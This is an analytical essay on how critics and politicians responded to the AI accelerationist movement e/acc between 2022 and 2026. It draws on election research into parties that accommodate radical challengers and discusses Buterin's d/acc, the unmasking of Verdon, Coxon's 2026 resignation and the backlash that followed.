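The evidence on AI persuaders is mixed on how accelerationists would respond to a chatbot. In the four experiments on promoting and debunking, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Many accelerationists probably both trust AI and use it often.

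The argument that worked after the Trump shooting may not help much either. Uncertainty about a crime is a reason to doubt a detailed story about who planned it, but safety advocates see uncertainty about the risks of advanced AI as a reason to slow down, while accelerationists see it as a reason not to regulate yet. To get further, a critic would have to ask accelerationists what evidence would change their estimate of the risk, and be ready to answer the same question.

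## Adopting part of a movement's programme

Critics and established politicians can respond to a movement by adopting part of its programme, which political scientists call accommodation. A critic may do this after talking with the movement's members and finding that they are right about something, while a politician may care more about how many votes the movement is winning. Both hope that fewer people will join the movement, and more will leave, once they can get some of what they want from somebody more respectable.

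Nearly all the evidence comes from Western European elections, where centre-left and centre-right parties have spent decades deciding how to handle radical right parties that campaign against immigration. Bolet and Foos point out that journalists face a similar choice. An unchallenged interview is probably their nearest equivalent to accommodation.

### Whom voters trust on an issue

An older theory of party competition places voters and parties along a line and assumes that people vote for the party closest to them. On this theory, a centre-right party that moves towards the radical right should win back the voters in between. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argued that established parties can also change how much an issue matters to voters and which party they trust to deal with it. In her theory, an established party has three options when a challenger campaigns on a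 new issue.

| Established party's response | Prominence of the issue | Whom voters trust on it | Expected effect on the challenger's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the issue | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Oppose the challenger's position | Rises | The challenger, more firmly than before | Rises |
| Accommodate the challenger's position | Rises | Some switch to the established party | Falls |

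Opposition backfires in this theory because it keeps voters thinking about the issue on which they trust the challenger most. A centre-left party might even want this effect if it expects to lose few voters to the radical right, because its loud attacks would then cost a centre-right rival more votes. *Position, Salience, and Ownership* (Meguid, 2008) describes the success or failure of such challengers as largely a by-product of competition between bigger parties.

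Accommodation also makes the issue more prominent, so it helps only if enough voters change whom they trust on it. Meguid expects them to, because an established party has experience of government and can turn a promise into law. In the 1970s, for example, the British Conservatives promised tighter immigration controls while the far-right National Front was winning votes. The National Front then took only 0.6% of the vote in the 1979 general election. Jean-Marie Le Pen, who led the French Front National for decades, predicted the opposite, saying that voters "prefer the original to the copy".

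Both predictions fit the same simple equation:

challenger's vote from the issue = share of voters who decide on the issue × share of those who agree with the challenger × share of those who trust it most

Suppose that 20% of voters decide on immigration, half of them agree with the radical right, and 80% of that half trust it most on the issue. Immigration then brings the radical right 8% of the vote. Now suppose that an established party copies its position, and the extra attention raises the share of voters who decide on immigration to 30%. If the share of agreeing voters who trust the radical right most falls to 50%, the issue brings it only 7.5% of the vote, as Meguid would expect. If that share falls only to 70%, the issue brings it 10.5%, and Le Pen is right. The radical right gains votes as long as the share stays above about 53%.

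Meguid tested her theory on votes for green and radical right parties in 17 countries from 1970 to 2000. The theory explained their successes and failures better than theories based on electoral rules, social conditions or distance between parties alone. But radical right parties have since become larger and more permanent, and an established party may find it harder to take an issue from a rival that voters have associated with it for 20 years.

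### Four decades of election results

Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi (2022), in *Does accommodation work?*, repeated the test with more recent elections. They measured how far established parties had moved on immigration by comparing what their manifestos said about multiculturalism and the national way of life with their manifestos for the previous election. They then compared 351 such moves, in 108 elections between 1976 and 2017, with changes in the radical right's vote.

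A party's vote total doesn't show how many voters it gained and how many it lost, so they also used surveys of 144,545 people, covering 70 elections, in which people reported how they had voted in that election and the one before. The table shows what happened when an established party moved one unit towards restricting immigration. One unit roughly means that restrictive statements in the party's manifesto became 2.7 times as common relative to liberal ones.

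| Outcome | Estimated change, in percentage points | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Radical right's share of the vote | Up 0.04 | Down 0.30 to up 0.37 |
| Voters it won from the party that moved | Up 0.08 | Up 0.01 to up 0.15 |
| Voters it lost to the party that moved | Up 0.04 | About zero to up 0.09 |
| Its net gain from the party that moved | Up 0.04 | Down 0.04 to up 0.13 |

Accommodation had no detectable effect on the radical right's share of the vote. Even at the most favourable end of the range, one unit of movement would reduce that share by 0.3 points, while it has grown by an average of 0.5 to 2 points per election since the mid-1980s. Krause and colleagues suggest that accommodation may do harm, because the radical right gained more voters from parties that moved than it lost to them. This suggestion goes a little beyond their main estimates, since the net gain could easily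 be zero.

The evidence of harm is stronger for some periods and parties. By the 2010s the net flow of voters towards the radical right after accommodation was statistically significant. Established parties also lost more voters when they copied a radical right party that had already won at least 5% of the vote in three elections in a row. Krause and colleagues ran many additional checks. In one that closely resembled Meguid's original analysis, accommodation slightly reduced the vote of parties that had not yet broken through, but similar checks did not confirm the result.

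All these figures are hard to interpret because parties don't move at random. A party is most likely to copy the radical right when it expects to lose voters to it, so the loss may be the reason for the move. The results held after adjusting for changes in public attitudes to immigration, but party strategists may see losses coming before pollsters do.

If accommodation doesn't work, other strategies may not work either. Cohen told the University of Mannheim that it is hardly possible to identify a more successful strategy, and that moderate parties probably accommodate because "they simply do not know what else to do".

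### Copying a party while refusing to work with it

In *How established parties reduce other parties' electoral support* (2018), Joost van Spanje and Nan Dirk de Graaf examined 296 election results of 28 Western European parties between 1944 and 2011. They found that copying a party's main policy reduced that party's vote mainly when the largest established competitor also ruled out all cooperation with it.

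In theory, people who want a policy have little reason to vote for a party that can never carry it out once a party that can govern offers something similar. *The Parroting the Pariah Effect* supports this with experiments and survey data on individual voters, which show that the votes the isolated party lost came from people who cared about policy. The Belgian boycott of Vlaams Blok also fits, since the party's vote collapsed only when its voters had a more respectable nationalist party to turn to.

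Krause and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their data, established parties that combined accommodation with a boycott lost more voters to the radical right than parties that accommodated without one. The studies cover different periods and parties, so each finding could be correct for its own data. Copying a boycotted party may have worked when voters thought that party had no chance of governing, and stopped working once radical right parties began to enter governments in neighbouring countries. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

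### Results from 2025 and 2026

Accommodation should be most likely to work when voters already care about immigration, because an established party that talks about it can hardly make it more prominent. Schwörer, Engler and Fernández-García (2026), in *When everyone talks about migration*, therefore looked only at 14 elections in which immigration and terrorism dominated public concern. They asked which of 37 established parties lost, on net, more than 5% of their previous voters to the radical right.

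| | Moved right on immigration | Did not move right |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-right parties | 7 of 10 lost heavily | 1 of 13 lost heavily |
| Centre-left parties | 2 of 5 lost heavily | 2 of 9 lost heavily |

The gap is large for the centre-right, but it partly reflects political scandals. The four parties involved in a major scandal had all moved right, and all lost heavily. Among the remaining parties, 5 of the 11 that moved right lost heavily, compared with 3 of the 22 that did not move right. Schwörer and colleagues conclude that moving right was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself for a heavy loss. The Austrian People's Party moved right in 2017 and won voters from the radical right.

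*Reporters lurking at the back-door* (Thesen, 2025) is the best recent evidence in defence of accommodation. Heavy news coverage of immigration can push established parties to the right and also raise the radical right's vote, as coverage of UKIP and terrorism seems to have done in Britain. A researcher who ignores this coverage may blame accommodation for gains that the coverage caused. According to Schwörer and colleagues, Thesen found that, after accounting for coverage of immigration and of radical right parties, accommodation was associated with slower growth in those parties' vote.

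In a speech in May 2025, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, warned that without stricter immigration rules Britain risked becoming an "island of strangers". *Accommodating the Radical Right* compares the same people's views before and after they could have heard about the speech. They came to see his Labour Party as more right-wing and more opposed to immigration, and their support for it fell. Support for the radical right party Reform UK did not detectably change. This is good evidence about the short-term effect of one speech, but voters might respond differently to a government that had reduced immigration.

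Copying may also change what people believe without changing how they vote. A paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that parties' supporters tend to adopt their party's new position, so copying would increase agreement with the radical right's ideas. May and Czymara write in *Mainstream parties adopting far-right rhetoric simply increases votes for far-right parties* that many Europeans held restrictive ideas about who belongs to the nation long before they voted on them. When an established party voices those ideas, these people may come to see that they can act on them.

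### Losing the party and winning the argument

Votes are an incomplete measure of success, because a party can achieve its main aim and still lose most of its voters, as UKIP did. In 2013 the Conservative prime minister David Cameron promised a referendum on leaving the European Union, but UKIP still won 12.6% of the vote in 2015. Its share fell to 1.8% in 2017, after the country had voted to leave and the Conservatives had taken up the cause.

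Whether that counts as a success for accommodation depends on what the critic feared. It might satisfy someone who objected to UKIP's leaders, but it gains nothing for someone who objected to leaving the European Union. Similarly, an AI safety advocate who adopted the demand for no regulation might leave e/acc without members, but would have conceded the point on which they opposed it.

Accepting a movement's point because it is right is different from copying it to win people over. If anti-vaccine campaigners identify a real side effect, doctors should acknowledge it even if doing so wins back nobody, because patients need to know. The election studies can't be used to decide such cases, because they measure whether changing position wins votes. One way to distinguish the two motives is to ask whether the critic would still hold the view if the movement disappeared.

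An honest concession can also be narrower than a tactical one. A critic can agree with Andreessen that excessive caution held back nuclear power, which has killed far fewer people than coal, and still deny that the same reasoning applies to AI. A party seeking votes has more reason to be vague about where its agreement ends.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the clearest attempt to adopt part of AI accelerationism. His essay *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, about six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, proposed "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration.

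Buterin concedes that technology has made people far healthier and richer, and that delaying it usually means more people die. He also shares Verdon's fear that rules made in the name of safety could give a few people control over everyone else. But he disagrees that faster is better for every technology, and he considers AI different from earlier inventions because it could become more capable than people and, in the worst case, wipe them out.

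Buterin's alternative is to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. These include better vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that let the public check false claims. He argues that when attacking is easy, frightened people turn to a strong central authority for protection, and that they need one less if they can protect themselves. This answers Verdon's warning about world government, because it offers some safety without requiring anyone to police every computer.

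Part of the idea is older than e/acc. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or delaying dangerous technologies and hastening those that protect against them. Buterin also had ties to AI safety before he wrote the essay, and in 2021 he donated a very large amount of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. He was a technologist stating what he already believed, so d/acc is closer to an honest concession than to a party copying its rival.

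He wanted to appeal to both sides. In the essay, he tells e/acc supporters that d/acc is a more selective version of their own view, and he tells effective altruists that it is much like differential development with more emphasis on freedom and democracy.

AI safety advocates had good reason to like Buterin's essay, because he was a famous technology enthusiast who took extinction seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears catastrophe and writes a weekly survey of AI news, praised the essay and named that week's issue after it. The obvious objection from safety advocates is that air filters and secure software may do little against an AI that can outwit everyone using them. Buterin went further on AI itself in a January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, where he favoured legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by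 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

Accelerationists were less united. Some treated Buterin as an ally who shared their optimism and distrust of central power, while others saw his selectivity as a polite way of slowing down. The emergency brake on computing is hard to reconcile with e/acc. Verdon's argument about variety also suggests an objection to the rest of the plan, since somebody has to decide which technologies are defensive, often before anyone knows how people will use them. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first. Buterin can reply that investors and donors already choose what to fund, and that favouring vaccines doesn't require banning anything.

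The name caught on somewhat. In 2024 the London start-up investor Entrepreneur First ran a programme for founders of defensive technology companies under the similar label "def/acc". But some of those founders might have started the same companies anyway, and nobody knows how many had ever considered themselves part of e/acc.

It is impossible to say whether d/acc drew people away from e/acc, because e/acc has no membership list and no pollster asked its followers what they believed before and after Buterin's essay. The essay also appeared within days of the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and of Forbes revealing that Beff Jezos was Verdon, either of which could have changed e/acc's following. A researcher could look for accounts that had "e/acc" in their profiles that autumn and count how many later changed it to "d/acc". The researcher would also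 have to count people who had previously wanted AI to slow down, since d/acc may have made acceleration more respectable to them.

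## How AI accelerationism grew and how its critics responded, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, critics of AI accelerationism mocked it, rebutted it, unmasked its best-known founder, debated him and, in Buterin's case, adopted part of his programme. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, but the order of events makes some explanations for accelerationism's growth more likely than others. E/acc, the online movement, is distinct from the demand for fast and lightly regulated AI, which many people support without using the label. The movement seems to have shrunk after 2024, as the demand gained powerful supporters.

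### From a joke on Twitter to a nightclub

Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism (e/acc) to Twitter in May 2022, in an announcement he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", or deliberately silly provocation. According to The New Atlantis, several people replied asking what e/acc was, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the technology industry, called its promoters "absolutely bonkers". Such replies gave e/acc a little extra reach, mostly among people who already followed arguments about technology on Twitter.

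The movement grew out of late-night voice chats on Twitter early in the pandemic. Many participants worked for large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble with their employers. Verdon said his friends became depressed because "the whole system" told them they were bad, and that he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were heroes. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, described this appeal less kindly in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, telling Dodds that e/acc was "a balm" for researchers who earn huge salaries automating other people's jobs.

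The founder and the critic agree that e/acc made its members feel better about their work. It had this appeal before investors or newspapers took much interest, so the appeal probably did more to attract the first recruits than money or hostile coverage did.

Investors soon gave the movement a much larger audience. In *The Automation Race*, the New York Times columnist Roose recalls hearing about e/acc around the end of 2022 and dismissing it as a "fringe novelty". A few months later, Marc Andreessen was joining its voice chats and declaring support. He and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked to Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me".

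An investor can easily add a label to a profile, and doing so can change what other people think they can safely say. An engineer who hid his opinions from his manager could now see that the head of Y Combinator shared them. Voters in the experiment on Donald Trump's expected victory became more open about their views when they learned that their neighbours agreed, and endorsements from investors may have worked similarly.

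Andreessen's support for e/acc came before most of the hostile coverage in national newspapers, which suggests that critics did not make the movement famous. By July 2023 Business Insider was describing e/acc as an obscure theory that he had embraced. Mother Jones traces the movement from a few anonymous accounts to Andreessen's manifesto that October, which caused so much discussion that the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein felt he had to rebut it. Klein warned, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), that treating society with contempt would turn people against policies that favour growth. His column may have introduced some readers to e/acc, but he was answering a famous investor whose essay had already spread.

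On 6 November 2023, hundreds of people filled a San Francisco nightclub for a party that Roose called "a coming-out bash of sorts" for the movement. The musician Grimes performed beneath a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". She told people that she deeply disagreed with e/acc and wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory". Earlier that year she had warned its founders that they were frightening people and prompting non-profits to campaign for regulation. But a famous performer makes a party more attractive and gives reporters a reason to cover it.

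### Seven weeks in late 2023

The party was one of five events in less than seven weeks that could have changed how far e/acc spread.

| Date in 2023 | Event | How it could have helped e/acc | How it could have hurt e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Andreessen publishes his manifesto | A famous investor endorses its founders | Readers associate it with the interests of the rich |
| 6 November | Supporters hold the nightclub party | Members meet and reporters write about them | Outsiders find it ridiculous |
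| 17 November | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Supporters unite against "doomers" | Safety advocates get publicity too |
| 27 November | Buterin publishes his essay on d/acc | Acceleration looks more respectable | Followers have a milder alternative |
| 1 December | Forbes identifies Jezos as Verdon | A hidden founder becomes a public speaker | The movement loses some of its mystery |

Altman's dismissal gave e/acc supporters a simple story because some board members had ties to effective altruism. One supporter called the decision an opening attack by "doomer" terrorists, and Verdon predicted that nobody would trust doomers again. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes how many journalists also presented the crisis as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists.

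That story was probably wrong about the board's motives. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that fear of extinction played little part, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and escaping their oversight. But people who read that two movements were fighting over OpenAI could easily conclude that the movements were similar in size. Effective altruism had far more resources, with foundations, salaried staff and billions of dollars in pledged donations, while e/acc had memes and a nightclub party. The coverage resembled the false balance of a televised debate, except that the journalists supplied the second side themselves.

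Two weeks later, Forbes identified Jezos as Verdon, with help from a laboratory that compared recordings of their voices. The magazine said publishing his name was in the public interest. The Jezos account had about 67,100 followers at the time, according to Studio Dirt. Verdon told Forbes he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of his persona was what algorithms amplified. He gave the same explanation on Manifold more than two years later, so he hadn't invented it in hindsight.

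After Forbes revealed his identity, Verdon accepted the publicity and used it to promote his AI hardware start-up, Extropic. Several of his fiercest opponents in AI safety sided with him against Forbes because they believed writers should be able to use pseudonyms. Roose wrote about a week later that the article had removed some of e/acc's mystique but did not seem to have dampened its followers' enthusiasm.

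A named physicist is also easier to invite onto a programme than an anonymous account. By the end of December, Verdon had appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. In *Ep 76* of his own podcast, the investor Lonsdale presented Verdon as a pioneer of an idea "going viral among tech's elite". A friendly interview seems to have helped the little-known Blair Cottrell in Australia. If such interviews helped Verdon too, being unmasked may have worked in his favour.

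In December 2023, 19 months after e/acc began as a partly joking tweet, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned a defence conference that the attitude behind "effective acceleration" was too dangerous for AI. Supporters took such warnings as proof that they had "trolled the right people", as Roose put it.

Verdon's debates with AI safety advocates are harder to assess. His opponents say he withdrew from a debate with Hendrycks and rejected one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In early 2024 he debated Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, for about three hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, and in 2026 he debated Buterin. Nobody seems to have surveyed listeners before and after either debate, so there is no way to tell whether the rebuttals persuaded enough of them to offset any increase in Verdon's audience.

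### How many members e/acc had

E/acc has no membership list, so the evidence of its size is indirect. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, looked for allies in the movement and told Dodds he had found no conferences, meetings, foundations or anything similar. An AI engineer did organise one gathering, and about 65 people came, including well-known founders and investors.

The Jezos account's 67,100 followers would have included journalists, opponents and people who enjoyed the jokes, as well as e/acc members. If one follower in 20 was a member, e/acc had about 3,400 members on Twitter, and if half were, it had about 33,500. The follower count doesn't show which guess is closer. A regular count of "e/acc" labels in Twitter profiles would be a better measure, though it would still miss supporters who kept quiet and include people who never removed the label.

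The signs from 2026 mostly point to decline. Large e/acc meetups in London had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. One essayist wrote that people hardly mentioned the movement any more on Twitter or technology podcasts. He thought this was because believing in AI no longer set people apart once everybody agreed that AI mattered. Someone else suggested that e/acc had little left to ask for after the government adopted many of its demands. Another observer pointed out that members never had much to do besides post.

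These explanations rest on impressions, but none of them attributes e/acc's decline to its critics. In the membership equation, the share of members leaving may have risen because they were bored or satisfied, without anyone changing their views. The decline therefore can't count as a success for ridicule, rebuttal or any other response unless evidence links the two.

### Katja Grace's suggestion that e/acc barely exists

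Film-makers remained interested in e/acc. *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about hopes and fears for AI, gave a substantial part of its running time to optimists, and perhaps more to Verdon than to any other optimist. Another team interviewed him for a film and had to defend giving him a platform. Verdon's opponents were now helping him reach an audience, if sometimes reluctantly. That team's interview took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety advocates write.

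Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, wondered in 2026 whether the movement deserved this attention. She had been talking with someone planning a documentary who wanted to know whom to interview from e/acc, and she could think of very few notable members. The three or so she had met each held their own unusual views, and she couldn't find a set of beliefs that members shared. Some seemed to hope that AI would replace humanity, while others thought AI was too ordinary or slow to be dangerous.

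The optimists in *The AI Doc* didn't help Grace understand the disagreement. They said that AI could cure diseases and that technology had usually been good for people, which nearly everyone in AI safety also believes. Grace acknowledged that they may have made better arguments that the film left out.

She suspected that e/acc "barely exists" and that other people make it seem more real than it is. Its opponents think about it because it annoys them, and it seems designed to be a good villain. Journalists want someone who disagrees with AI safety advocates, and an outspoken accelerationist makes a better interview than a more typical opponent, whom she imagined as an OpenAI employee who has heard of AI risk but never got around to thinking about it. People who enjoy trolling then adopt the label because of the same qualities that attract attention to it.

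Some people who replied agreed with her, and one called e/acc "a brief meme, which died". Others thought she was looking for the wrong thing. They argued that anyone who thinks the danger from AI is negligible has an obvious reason to want its benefits sooner, and that many such people work in technology without calling themselves e/acc or spending time on forums. A self-described supporter said the movement looked non-existent because it was decentralised and its members disagreed about many things.

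Another reply divided e/acc into camps. The smallest believed machines deserved to replace people. A second used the slogan "accelerate at all costs" because it was catchier than their real complaint, that AI safety might repeat the mistakes of the campaign against nuclear power. The largest saw AI regulation as a grab for power or an unfair attempt to stop China's rise. Someone else objected to counting every AI optimist as a member, since the founding text is about the will of the universe and a coming technological singularity, and many people who like AI believe in neither.

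Grace's explanation, that opponents and journalists were keeping the movement alive, fits 2026, when its founder was still getting invitations after its meetups had shrunk. It fits the early years less well, because Andreessen and Tan were neither annoyed opponents nor journalists looking for balance. Her evidence from personal acquaintance is also weak, since an AI safety researcher probably meets few accelerationists and may meet unusual ones.

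Much of the disagreement disappears if "e/acc" means only the people who used the label. They may have been few even in 2023, while people who wanted AI to develop quickly were common throughout. A film that picks Verdon to represent the second group could make his physics look more popular than it is and leave out the more common reason for wanting speed, that the risk seems small.

### The demand for speed wins powerful supporters

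Accelerationism's political influence came mostly through companies, donors and elected officials. In 2024 Andreessen and other technology investors backed Donald Trump for president. On the first day of his second term in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. Weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety.

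That August, supporters of light regulation launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It began with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Lonsdale, the investor who had hosted Verdon. A group with that much money doesn't need a large following to get politicians' attention. It may not have needed e/acc either, because industries were funding campaigns against regulation long before the label existed.

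404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that backing Trump had backfired on the accelerationists. "Decel" is the movement's insult for anyone who wants to slow technology down.

The ideas also spread without their most extreme supporters. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, says that when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026, its pitch to investors depended heavily on the claim that the industry was about to create superhuman AI. In her view, the beliefs behind the race to build it have spread beyond the industry's fringes, but people pass over their stranger parts. She regards much of this as hype, so she is also criticising AI safety advocates who think such systems are close. Her account suggests that a movement's conclusions can become respectable even when most people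 have never heard the original arguments for them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 support for AI safety rose suddenly, and accelerationists, rather than their critics, had to decide how to respond. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted a seven-tweet thread. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

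Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he also published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views for Coxon's resignation within five days, 28 times as many as for the resignation of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024.

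View counts overstate how many people saw a post, because someone who sees it several times can be counted more than once. The colleagues' replies may have mattered as much as the size of the audience. An employee who feared looking disloyal could now see a senior researcher agree with Coxon under his own name, and then see the chief executive partly agree. That makes speaking out seem less risky, as it did for e/acc when Andreessen and Tan put the label in their profiles.

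The opposition also responded quickly. Two days after the resignation, the conservative website Townhall declared in a headline that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated" (Bolt, 2026, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*). Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)*, an opinion article in a London student newspaper, that on 16 September an account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Around the same time, Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

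e/acc had chosen its name four years earlier to mock effective altruism, which government accounts were now attacking too. Mathur says that e/acc returned to the centre of the argument about AI that autumn. But he also credits Andreessen with launching the movement alongside Verdon, whereas earlier reports say Andreessen joined after it began. By 2026 some writers were using "e/acc" for everyone who wanted faster AI development, so more mentions of the name wouldn't necessarily mean more members.

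### Who was behind the backlash

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to trace the attacks. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to behave more responsibly, so he belongs to the side under attack.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts spreading criticism of AI safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared. Some tweets called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. The arguments were old, but each became much more frequent straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks an essay by Amodei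 in the same month also drew attention to METR.

Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. Johnston names two industry-linked groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. He also names Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House. But some people without known industry ties also posted heavily, and a few critics on the left dismissed fears about AI as marketing by AI companies.

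The people Johnston accuses argue that AI safety is the real influence campaign. They say wealthy donors pay for warnings about AI to promote left-wing or globalist causes, or to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Johnston grants that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. Mathur, who criticises both camps, points to Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety and could make billions of dollars from his stake in Anthropic. Tallinn says he invests because he is terrified that AI will kill everyone.

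Each side can therefore show that money supports the other, but that doesn't settle who is right or whether either side coordinated its posts.

Johnston's evidence for coordination is only suggestive. A planned campaign would produce a spike after 8 September, but so would thousands of people reacting separately to the biggest AI story of the month. Private instructions, payments for posts or identical wording from supposedly unconnected accounts would be stronger evidence. Because Johnston started by looking for accounts that took part, he can show that industry-linked accounts were active, but not what share of all criticism came from them. That would require a fair sample of everyone who criticised AI safety that month. The argument about liability law is also an ordinary policy position, so counting it as an attack makes the hostile campaign look larger.

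Johnston believes the backlash is working in many ways, and posts from the White House support his view where officials are concerned. The public may have moved the other way. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which the importance people attached to AI rose more in a week than it had in the previous year. He also describes a "preference cascade" in favour of AI safety, in which people who had kept their opinions to themselves voiced them after seeing others do so. Altman and Musk joined Amodei in calling for ways to pace the most advanced development, which suggests that not everyone with money in AI wants it to go faster.

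It isn't clear whether the attacks added to Coxon's audience. The thread had 169 million views by 13 September and 173 million when Johnston published his article on 25 September. Nearly all of those views came in the first five days, so later criticism can have added little to the thread's reach, though it could still have drawn attention to AI safety more generally.

### The November elections

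The midterm elections gave the industry's campaign groups a chance to use their money to win political support. The Trump White House had joined the attacks on AI safety advocates, but its party lost control of legislation in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

The result alone is weak evidence of what voters thought of accelerationism, because people choose between parties on many issues at once. The national swing was so large that many candidates would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. A better test of the money's effect would compare candidates the groups supported with similar candidates they ignored.

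### Why the causes are hard to separate

Different explanations account for different parts of accelerationism's growth. Verdon's promise to make engineers feel like heroes helps explain who joined at the start, but not why a president would call fears of AI a hoax. Commercial interest explains the super PACs much better than the late-night conversations among anonymous engineers in 2022. Citation Needed's complaint that these philosophies suit people who are getting rich is more persuasive about the investors who endorsed e/acc than about the employees who started it. Hendrycks told Dodds that competition between companies drives the major events in AI, and that ideologies "don't really matter that much". If he is right, companies would have raced even without e/acc.

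Party politics became more important later. Around the end of 2023, The New Atlantis reported an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. By September 2026, opponents of AI safety were calling it woke, and so was the White House. People who picked up this view from a favourite politician may never have heard of Verdon, so rebutting his arguments would be unlikely to change their minds.

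Critics' attention could have helped accelerationism grow at every stage, but its effect is especially hard to measure. AI was improving quickly, and each impressive product gave people a reason to think about both accelerationists and safety advocates. Critics also responded in several ways at once, so a change in e/acc's following at the end of 2023 could have had any of several causes.

There was also no similar movement that critics ignored to compare with e/acc. Researchers who study Reddit can compare a banned forum with similar forums that stayed open, but every accelerationist on Twitter lived through the same events. Klein wrote his rebuttal because Andreessen's manifesto was already popular, and film-makers sought out Verdon because he was already well known. A graph of criticism and support would therefore probably show both rising together, whether critics were helping the movement,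 slowing it down or making no difference.

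## What engagement could mean for AI safety communication

AI safety advocates have disagreed about whether to answer e/acc. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them write, asked for the best serious critiques of the movement, one member replied that effective altruists spent too much time arguing with e/acc online and should generally ignore it, but that engaging with other accelerationists was important. Another member had also leaned towards ignoring e/acc but now had doubts, because the president of Y Combinator and the chief executive of the software company Notion had started identifying as e/acc. This member wrote that ignoring the movement might slow its growth, but might also let it win over people whom a strong counter-argument would have dissuaded.

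### Whether to ignore e/acc

The member who favoured silence thought that e/acc's arguments were unusually bad and that the movement was neither powerful nor persuasive. Bad arguments are a weak reason for silence, because the vaccine denier in Schmid and Betsch's experiments made them too and still swayed listeners when nobody answered him. The claim about power soon became outdated, as famous investors took up the label and then backed a winning presidential candidate. By 2026 it was partly true again, since few people still talked about e/acc, but the White House supported fast and lightly regulated AI. The advice to ignore e/acc and answer more influential accelerationists has therefore held up better than the reasons for it.

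The case for answering e/acc assumes that some people have heard its arguments but are still undecided, and that a reply would reach them. Such people probably exist, but they are hard to reach. A critic who posts a rebuttal to their own followers mostly reaches people who already agree with the critic, some of whom may be hearing of e/acc for the first time.

Neither member considered what else advocates could do with the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. A view doesn't mean anyone changed their mind, but most of those viewers had probably never heard of e/acc, and the advocates could make their case without mentioning it.

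### How far evidence from other movements applies

A doctor can correct a false claim about a vaccine by citing the vaccine's safety record, but much of accelerationism can't be rebutted this way because it consists of goals rather than factual claims. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists among e/acc's main arguments that intelligence and energy use should drive each other towards infinity.

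The kind of answer a critic can give depends on the claim.

| Accelerationist claim | Kind of claim | How a critic could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive caution held back nuclear power | History | Accept it or dispute it with evidence |
| Controlling AI would require a world government | Prediction about politics | Point to treaties that worked without one |
| AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Forecast | Compare reasons, and ask what would change the estimate |
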